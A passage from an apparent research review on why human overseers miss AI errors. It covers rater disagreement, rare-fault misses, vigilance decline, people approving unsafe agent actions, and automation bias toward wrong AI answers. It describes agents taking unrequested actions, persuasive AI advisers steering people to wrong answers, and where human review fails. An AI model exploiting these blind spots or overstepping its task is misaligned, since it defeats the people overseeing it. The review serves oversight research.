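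Ehrlinger and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, replied in 2008 that correcting for unreliable tests shrank the overestimates but left most of them in place, and that offering money for accurate estimates did not remove them. The correction accounts for noise in the tests, but not for the possibility that everyone makes much the same guess. In 2020 Gignac and Zajenkowski compared 929 people's intelligence scores with their own estimates, using methods meant to avoid the artefact, and found almost no effect. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) used grammar and logic tests, taken by several thousand people, to examine whether weaker performers are worse at telling which of their answers are right. A model that assumed they are worse fitted the data better than one that assumed everyone is equally good at it.

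For confidence weighting, the narrower finding matters more than the famous graph. If Jansen and colleagues are right, confidence is least informative for the raters who make the most errors. A developer could check this by comparing each rater's stated confidence with their accuracy against gold labels before giving that confidence any weight.

### When psychiatrists disagree

Training cannot remove every disagreement, because skilled people can differ over what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience to rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other problems. After a 90-minute practice session with the scoring guide, each psychiatrist rated every response from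 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on all eight. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most over responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over responses about attention deficit disorder.

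The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. In an interview afterwards, Rater C said they gave high marks only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible clinical principles. If so, the average of their scores doesn't represent any of their judgements, and adding more psychiatrists wouldn't make it more accurate.

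The evidence for this is good on limits and weaker elsewhere. Even on limits, the scoring guide may be partly responsible. It required a "clear role statement" for a 4, which supports Rater C's reading. But it described a 2 as both lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so a response that lacked a disclaimer but didn't overstep had no obvious score. If the raters' job was to apply the designers' standard, the first of Coyne's three roles, then some of Rater A's high marks were errors.

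Jafari and colleagues also argue that Rater C was consistent across factors, finding the responses both less adequate and more harmful than the other two raters did. They cite Rater C's average scores of 4.73 for severity of harm and 4.78 for likelihood of harm. But a 5 on the guide's scale means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C judged the responses safer than the other two did. Scores that high also help explain the poor agreement on harm, because when nearly every response seems harmless, raters have few real differences to agree about. Since each psychiatrist rated each response only once, we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent from day to day.

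A model that always predicted a 2 would be right about 92% of Rater C's scores for disclosing limits. But it would be predicting errors only if the developer had decided that Rater C's standard was wrong.

### Errors that shrink, persist or grow with skill

Expertise most reliably reduces failures of recognition. In the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, grandmasters and international masters saw the best move at once in half of the cases, and candidate masters in 9%. Skill also helped players recover from a worse first idea. On three of the four problems, grandmasters and international masters who had not seen the best move at once still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters. On a fifth, easier problem, the familiar solution misled none of the experts, but fewer than half of the average players solved the problem when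 that solution was available.

Errors caused by where people direct their attention can persist at any level of experience. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews five papers on unexpected objects in radiology. Some used findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass, which addresses the objection that radiologists in the gorilla experiment had no reason to look for a gorilla. *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (Williams et al., 2021) reported that 66% of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules missed such a mass, compared with 3% of 30 radiologists told to look for a wider range of problems. Neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss it, so the instructions were a much better predictor than either.

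The clearest evidence that some errors increase with skill comes from tasks close to a person's own field. When Frensch and Sternberg changed the deeper rules of bridge, expert players' performance suffered more than novices' did. Wiley found that people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than others on word puzzles that suggested a wrong answer from baseball. Bilalić and colleagues object that none of these people were experts at the task they were given. A better-controlled repeat also reversed one finding of this type, that bar staff misjudge the surface of water in a tilted glass. Even within chess, however, stronger players err more often in some positions.

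A programmer who starts reviewing an AI system's code after twenty years of reviewing colleagues' code may be in the same position as the bridge players. Human programmers who do the difficult parts of a job well usually get the simple parts right too, so a reviewer who has learned this will skim the simple parts. If an AI system's mistakes don't follow the same order of difficulty, the reviewer will miss some of them. The bridge experts' play got worse by more than the novices' did when the rules changed, but the experts still played better, and the experienced reviewer would probably still catch more faults than a beginner.

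## Missing rare faults in long reviews

Most overseers encounter faults far less often than the experts in the *EduPanel* experiment did. AISI lists as an open problem how human auditors can catch rare failures in a stream of AI work that is nearly all fine. An auditor may miss faults because they are rare, because the work goes on for hours, or both. Predicting the misses requires knowing which, since a break might relieve tiredness but would not make faults more common.

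### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones and how readily the reviewer calls an item faulty. It places each item on a scale by how suspicious it looks to the reviewer. The scores of sound items form a bell curve centred on 0, and those of faulty items form an equally wide curve centred higher up. The curves overlap because some sound items look odd and some faulty ones look clean. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects every item above it.

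The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). Researchers calculate it from a reviewer's results:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty items the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items the reviewer rejects. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The *EduPanel* experts had a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

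Now take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few errors as possible in total. If half the items are faulty, the best threshold lies midway between the curves, at 1, and the reviewer misses 16% of the faults and wrongly rejects 16% of the sound items. If a share p of the items is faulty, the best threshold is:

threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

When p is 1%, this gives 1 + ln(99)/2, or about 3.3. The curve for faulty items is centred on 2, so about 90% of them fall below the threshold and the reviewer approves them. In a batch of 10,000 items, the reviewer misses 90 of the 100 faults and wrongly rejects about 5 sound items. Keeping the old threshold would catch 84 of the faults but wrongly reject nearly 1,600 sound items.

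Misses can rise from 16% to 90% without fatigue. The reviewer's d′ is still 2, and the reviewer may be as alert and careful as before. Overall accuracy rises from 84% to 99%, so a manager who tracks only accuracy would think the reviews had improved.

Minimising total errors is a poor goal if a missed fault does much more harm than a false rejection. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, this exactly offsets the rarity of faults, and the best threshold returns to 1.

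### Searches for rare targets

Real people also miss more when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. Misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The rise was smaller than signal detection theory predicts for someone minimising total errors. If the searchers' false alarm rate was also 7% when half the images held a target, their d′ was about 3, and the threshold that minimised total errors when 1% of images held a target would have missed about 53% of targets.

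A stricter threshold only partly explains why reviewers miss rare faults. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the usual finding that hits and false alarms both fall when targets become rare, as they would under a stricter threshold. But searchers also answer "absent" sooner and look at fewer objects. A code reviewer who stops reading before the faulty line will miss it, whatever their threshold for flagging a line. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people in some experiments got used to pressing the "absent" key. Someone who has clicked "approve" fifty times could also start clicking it out of habit.

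Trained professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancers and 50 normal cases to the regular workload of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The second reading took place outside normal clinical work, so rarity was not the only difference, but the images were the same, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the gap. Airport screeners have also shown the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence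 effect with probe trials*.

A particular kind of fault can be rare even where faults in general are common. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain categories at the same time. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category targets. When only a fifth of the targets came from the categories, they missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category targets. A reviewer who finds a naming error in every other patch may still be prone to miss a security hole that appears once a year.

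These results predict how often reviewers will miss faults, but not which faults they will miss. *Errors in visual search* concluded that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost completely random, so a person who overlooks one today might well find it tomorrow. People were more likely to miss the same target repeatedly when it was hard to see. An error model could therefore be better at predicting which subtle faults a reviewer will miss than which obvious ones.

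### The decline of detection over time

Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of how well people keep watch over long periods during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals. In the test he described in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, about one a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened roughly 12 times every half-hour. Detection fell by about 10 to 15% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The double jumps were as rare at the start as at the end, so their rarity alone can't explain the decline.

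Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. Some of it may occur because people often practise with frequent signals, begin the real watch expecting too many, and become more reluctant to respond as they learn how rare signals are. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley found a steeper decline in people who had been led to expect frequent signals. Other researchers think the task is so dull that attention drifts, or that continuous watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than people can restore it.

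False alarms help separate these accounts. If watchers have only become more reluctant to respond, false alarms should fall along with hits, and d′ should stay the same. If their attention is failing, hits should fall without a matching drop in false alarms, which lowers d′.

Rarity and inattention may also be connected. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. As their title indicates, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, the alert reviewer in the worked example shows that rarity could raise misses without inattention, but not that it usually does.

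Mackworth's result may not fully apply to reviewing AI output. His signals lasted only a moment, whereas a code patch or an X-ray stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. A reviewer whose attention lapses can look again, but only if they notice the lapse.

### People approving the work of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in steps, such as running commands or sending emails, and many ask a person to approve a step before taking it. Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people approved steps they should have refused.

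| Experiment | Share of requests that were faulty | Faulty requests approved | Sound requests rejected | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 50% | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds (median) |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 40% | 6% | 8 seconds (mean) |
| Anthropic, coding session | one request per session | 86% | not reported | not reported |

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each. In one scenario, an agent asks to send an approved auditor a file built from data the user said must not leave. People who saw only a short description of each request approved more than half of the unsafe ones. The description often left out the evidence they needed. Rarity and long hours don't explain these errors well, because half of all requests were unsafe and the session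 took about 20 minutes.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people approve or deny each of 18 actions in a simulated day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Faults were again common and the session was short, yet people approved these 7 actions 40% of the time. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome.

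Only the study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested rare faults. Partway through a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is the best evidence of fatigue in people supervising agents, but fatigue may not be the only cause. After fifty harmless prompts, a tester is more tired and also has more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Without knowing how often testers refused safe commands, we can't tell whether they had stopped reading or had raised their threshold for refusing. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached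 fifty prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Fatigue explains even less of the overall result, since testers missed about 83% of the commands early on. Rarity may have contributed, but so may the knowledge that they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. An experiment could separate these causes by varying how many dangerous commands people see before the one that counts, while keeping its position in the session fixed. (Anthropic published the study to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.)

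Approval rates from real use are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The rejected plans show that users don't accept everything, but 97% could be close to the right approval rate for permission prompts if nearly all commands are safe.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of these in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second, while their line-by-line comments fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had learned to trust good code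 would have kept inspecting it as closely. But reviewers also have less to comment on when code is better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality, so the results are consistent with agents improving as well as with reviewers becoming less careful.

Workload better explains the decline in careful review at a software company that set out to double its output with AI, described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Pull requests roughly tripled and the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment about doubled. The share of pull requests with a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but many defects never lead to a reversal. The pattern suggests that reviewers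 had a fixed amount of time for careful work, which could explain the decline even if they were not tired and did not believe faults were rare.

Some people also check less on purpose. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some participants described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, while others noticed only afterwards that their attention had slipped. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when new and more than 40% once experienced, but they also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

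### Attempts to catch more rare faults

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised detection of rare targets. That remedy was to insert bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, then return to rare targets without feedback. False alarms also rose.

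Signal detection theory predicts that drawback. Suppose the reviewer's manager in the worked example adds 1,000 planted faults to the 10,000 items, which raises the share of faulty items to 10%. The best threshold then falls to about 2.1. A reviewer who adopts it misses 54 of the 100 real faults instead of 90, but wrongly rejects about 177 sound items instead of 5 and has 1,000 more items to read. That may be worthwhile for commands that could delete a database, but not for spelling corrections.

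The effort of planting faults might be better spent on a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each image. But planted faults also let a manager measure how many a reviewer catches.

Incentives can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, although prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* tested two other remedies, but the second, misleading reviewers about their results, would be hard to keep up in a workplace.

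Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better evidence can reduce both. Hossain and colleagues gave some participants the user's original instructions, the history of the task and a statement of what the pending action would do. These participants approved 24% of unsafe requests instead of 55%, and rejected 14% of sound ones instead of 8%. Their d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so most of the improvement came from better distinguishing unsafe requests from sound ones, not from greater suspicion. Their median decision took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the short prompt. Most of the benefit came from the added information, since a plain chronological log of the same facts lowered unsafe approvals to 33%, and the difference between 33% and 24% could have been chance.

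Asking people less often might preserve their attention for the requests that matter. In a simulation, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that sending more actions to a reviewer who tires can make the outcome less safe. But the simulation assumes this fatigue, and Yan's experiment with real people did not show that asking less often helps. In one version, an AI model let 8 of the 18 actions through and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that went too far. Excessive actions therefore made up 70% of these users' prompts, compared with 39% for users who were asked about all 18. Less fatigue and more frequent faults should both have improved detection, but the users with fewer prompts approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% for the others. The difference could be noise, and these users may have assumed that the model had already dealt with anything dangerous.

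## Deferring to the AI under review

If Yan's users assumed that a model had already screened out anything dangerous, they showed automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a code reviewer believes an AI system's false claim that a function is safe. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, such as when a reviewer reads only the lines that an automated scanner has highlighted and misses a fault elsewhere.

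Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias can lead a reviewer to believe the AI's answer, and confirmation bias can then lead the reviewer to favour evidence that supports the answer while checking it.

### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

An overseer who tends to agree with the AI does well when it is right and badly when it is wrong. Total accuracy combines the two:

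total accuracy = (share the AI gets right × accuracy on those items) + (share it gets wrong × accuracy on those items)

Three imaginary reviewers show how much the total can hide.

| Reviewer | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Total if the AI is right 75% of the time | Total if the AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 100% | 0% | 75% | 95% |
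| Mostly defers | 90% | 14% | 71% | 86% |
| Relies on own judgement | 75% | 59% | 71% | 74% |

A manager who saw only that two reviewers had each scored 71% would not know that one accepts 86% of the AI's wrong answers and the other accepts 41%. Accepting every answer scores higher than either reviewer, although it catches no mistakes. The scores become more misleading as the AI improves. When the AI is right 95% of the time, the reviewer who mostly defers scores 12 points higher than the more independent one but still misses most of the mistakes.

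In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 65% of the time when the AI's prediction was correct and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Adding an explanation of the prediction did not change the 34% figure.

### Questioning the AI

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with simple deference, meaning accepting the AI's answer every time. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had already put the questions directly to a language model, which got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They recorded their own guess, questioned the model as they liked, and then gave a final answer.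 The instructions included techniques for catching mistakes, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. Simple deference would have scored 75%.

Recchia and colleagues report counts that allow a rough split of that 71% by whether the model was right. Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong (38%), which implies about 82% on the questions it got right. They did worse than if they had always accepted the model's answer, because they rejected about 100 of its right answers and corrected only 72 of its wrong ones. They therefore showed both what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and what it calls under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

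Even 38% overstates how often participants caught the model out. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the model's wrong answers, the participant drew out a contradiction or worked out the right answer from the model's replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

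Participants had some sense of when the model was wrong. An average shift would have taken an undecided person to about 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. The difference helps, but the person would still have ended up favoring the wrong answer.

Half of the participants began by reading arguments that the model had written for both answers. They moved less towards the model's own answer than the other participants did, and were more often right when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to analyse separately the cases where the model's answer was wrong, so the benefit in those cases needs to be replicated.

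Reasoning tests did little to identify the better judges. Accuracy correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at syllogisms, so the two scores accounted for about 6% and 2% of the variation between people. Neither score predicted accuracy once the statistical models included other variables. However, four questions per person is a noisy measure of ability, so the true link with reasoning could be stronger. Offering a £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

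### Checking the answer online

Recchia and colleagues' second study gave people more time and an independent source of evidence. They hired 106 freelancers, who each judged 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, whose answers were again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. Half also received a GPT-4-written list of points to check.

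The freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Freelancers with the list also moved less towards GPT-4's right answers than the others did, but just as far towards its wrong ones, so the list seems to have increased doubt only when GPT-4 was right.

Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later batch of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. They suggest that people who found support for any part of the AI's argument became more confident in its conclusion.

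That is plausible, but some questions may mislead people and models alike. If the most accessible web pages support the wrong option, an unbiased researcher will also become more confident in it. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to choose at random who sees the AI's answer before starting research, then compare results on the questions the AI got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had only ten people, not randomly assigned, who researched the questions without any AI answer. Those ten scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else.

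These ten people's scores ranged from 50% to 90%. The scores of the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points. If everyone had the same 74% chance of answering each of 48 questions correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. So which freelancer did the work hardly affected total accuracy. People who rely on the same AI answer share its mistakes, and a majority vote among them will repeat many of those mistakes.

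### An earlier and more hopeful result

Recchia and colleagues followed up an Anthropic experiment that Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues chose tasks on which their model did better than ordinary people but worse than experts, then let non-experts consult it by chat. One task used exam questions from a test called MMLU. The other, QuALITY, used questions about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to read.

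| Test | People alone | Model asked directly | People with the model | Estimate if people answer what they know and otherwise defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 57% | 75% | 76% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 59% | 77% | 72% |

People with the model did better than either people or the model alone. They also beat the best scores the model achieved when given more elaborate prompts, which were 66% and 67%. Bowman and colleagues found this encouraging for research on scalable oversight, but did not take it as proof that chatting with a model is a safe way to oversee it.

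The last column of the table is a rough calculation of how much people could gain even if they couldn't tell when the model is wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses the rest would score 57%. If they instead accept the model's answer to every question they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they would score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 76%. The calculation assumes that people know which answers they know, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the others.

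Recchia and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in Bowman and colleagues' data. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model produced the gain, one might expect longer conversations to end in better answers. But hard questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model did harm.

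The reanalysis weakens the case for optimism on MMLU. People can improve on a model because they have knowledge it lacks, and this advantage will shrink as models' knowledge grows. The QuALITY result holds up better. Conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy on QuALITY, and participants did better than the rough calculation predicts. They often asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the story, which let them check a claim without already knowing the answer.

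Bowman and colleagues acknowledged other limits of both tests. They counted only four participants per test, after removing one from each group who had beaten the model unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers rarely do. Access to the model raised average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. When the four participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time.

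### People and AI systems as teams

Experiments outside AI safety show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. In an example cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI scored 73%, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%.

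*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining a human and an AI gained 0.46 over the human alone when the human was better at the task, but lost 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was better. The second case resembles AISI's "systematic human error" problem, in which the model knows more than the rater.

A newer synthesis covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 estimate comes from the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. But it agrees with the estimate from the earlier synthesis, even though the two share almost no studies.

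Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Explanations could produce this gain without helping people catch mistakes, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their total accuracy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task.

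### AI critics

One response to human error is to have an AI system point out faults for the overseer. OpenAI tested this on computer code with a model called CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and record them, and these records served as the correct answers for judging critiques. They then used contractors' ratings of critiques to train CriticGPT.

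CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code unaided, even though these contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For bugs ChatGPT produced itself, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. This is a trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the critic, rather than the human reviewer, now sets the threshold for reporting a bug.

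Contractors who edited a critique from CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. The edited reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and included fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by contractors working alone. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments but seldom added their own. Reviewers who work this way can remove some of the critic's false alarms, but they are likely to miss the bugs it misses.

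McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference reflects useful selection, because the raters with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged. Some may also reflect deference to the critique, but without gold labels nobody can say how much. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones.

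A year later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raised the related worry that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI's help cause this deference. Google DeepMind had raters check sentences from its Gemini models for factual accuracy, with different groups seeing different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right about 60% of the time.

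Raters who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71% for unaided raters. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the fact-checker was right, and from 62% to 64% when it was wrong, though the second increase could be chance. Raters who saw opposing AI arguments did no better or worse than unaided raters in either case.

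In a later round, when the raters had more practice, showing them evidence alone no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A model that predicts assisted raters' errors would therefore need updating as their skill changes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged pairs of statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after an AI system argued for one or both. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between opposing arguments, but went from 51% to 49% after they heard from a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong statement half the time, so people who always deferred to it would have scored 50%. The debate result is encouraging, although 58% is not far above the 50% expected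 from guessing.

### What predicts deference to a wrong answer

The kind of mistake an AI makes is one of the clearest predictors of whether people will catch it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

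People also tend to defer more when they know less, and their initial confidence is a rough guide to how much they know. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In their first experiment, each additional 10 points of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 11%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also links low confidence in one's own judgement to greater reliance on automation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance, but the participants in Jones and colleagues' and Recchia and colleagues' experiments all did this and still accepted many wrong answers.

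Attitudes also help predict who will defer. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors, and this attitude predicted performance better than demographics. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Among Jones and colleagues' participants, those who scored high on "need for cognition", roughly a liking for effortful thinking, resisted persuasion best.

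When Jones and colleagues told people the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had consistently given wrong advice persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 48% when they got no feedback. These assistants were instructed to persuade, so the figures may be too high for ordinary AI answers, but many raters also get no feedback.

The effort of disagreeing has a smaller effect. Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both correct and incorrect, when they had to supply a replacement. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and it made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on time pressure.

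People don't always defer to a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tended to resist an AI's judgement that someone was lying, and they resisted more as the AI expressed more confidence. Predictions of deference therefore need to account for what the AI concludes as well as how confident it seems.

The AI's own reliability on an item may be the most useful predictor of mistakes by an overseer who defers heavily. Someone who accepts every answer makes the same mistakes as the AI. Jain and colleagues measured their AI fact-checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often the verdicts agreed. It was wrong on about 40% of the 280 low-confidence sentences and about 8% of the rest (calculated from their totals). This method can't flag mistakes that the AI makes consistently, and it may become less reliable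 if developers train the AI to win approval.

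## Errors of the people who rate AI answers for training

Raters who compare two AI answers usually have no AI verdict to defer to. Their errors come from the answers, the instructions, or their own knowledge, habits and state of mind. Researchers have studied these errors extensively, but most preference data has no gold labels, so each study needs a substitute for the truth. The reliability of its findings depends on how accurate that substitute is.

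### When raters disagree

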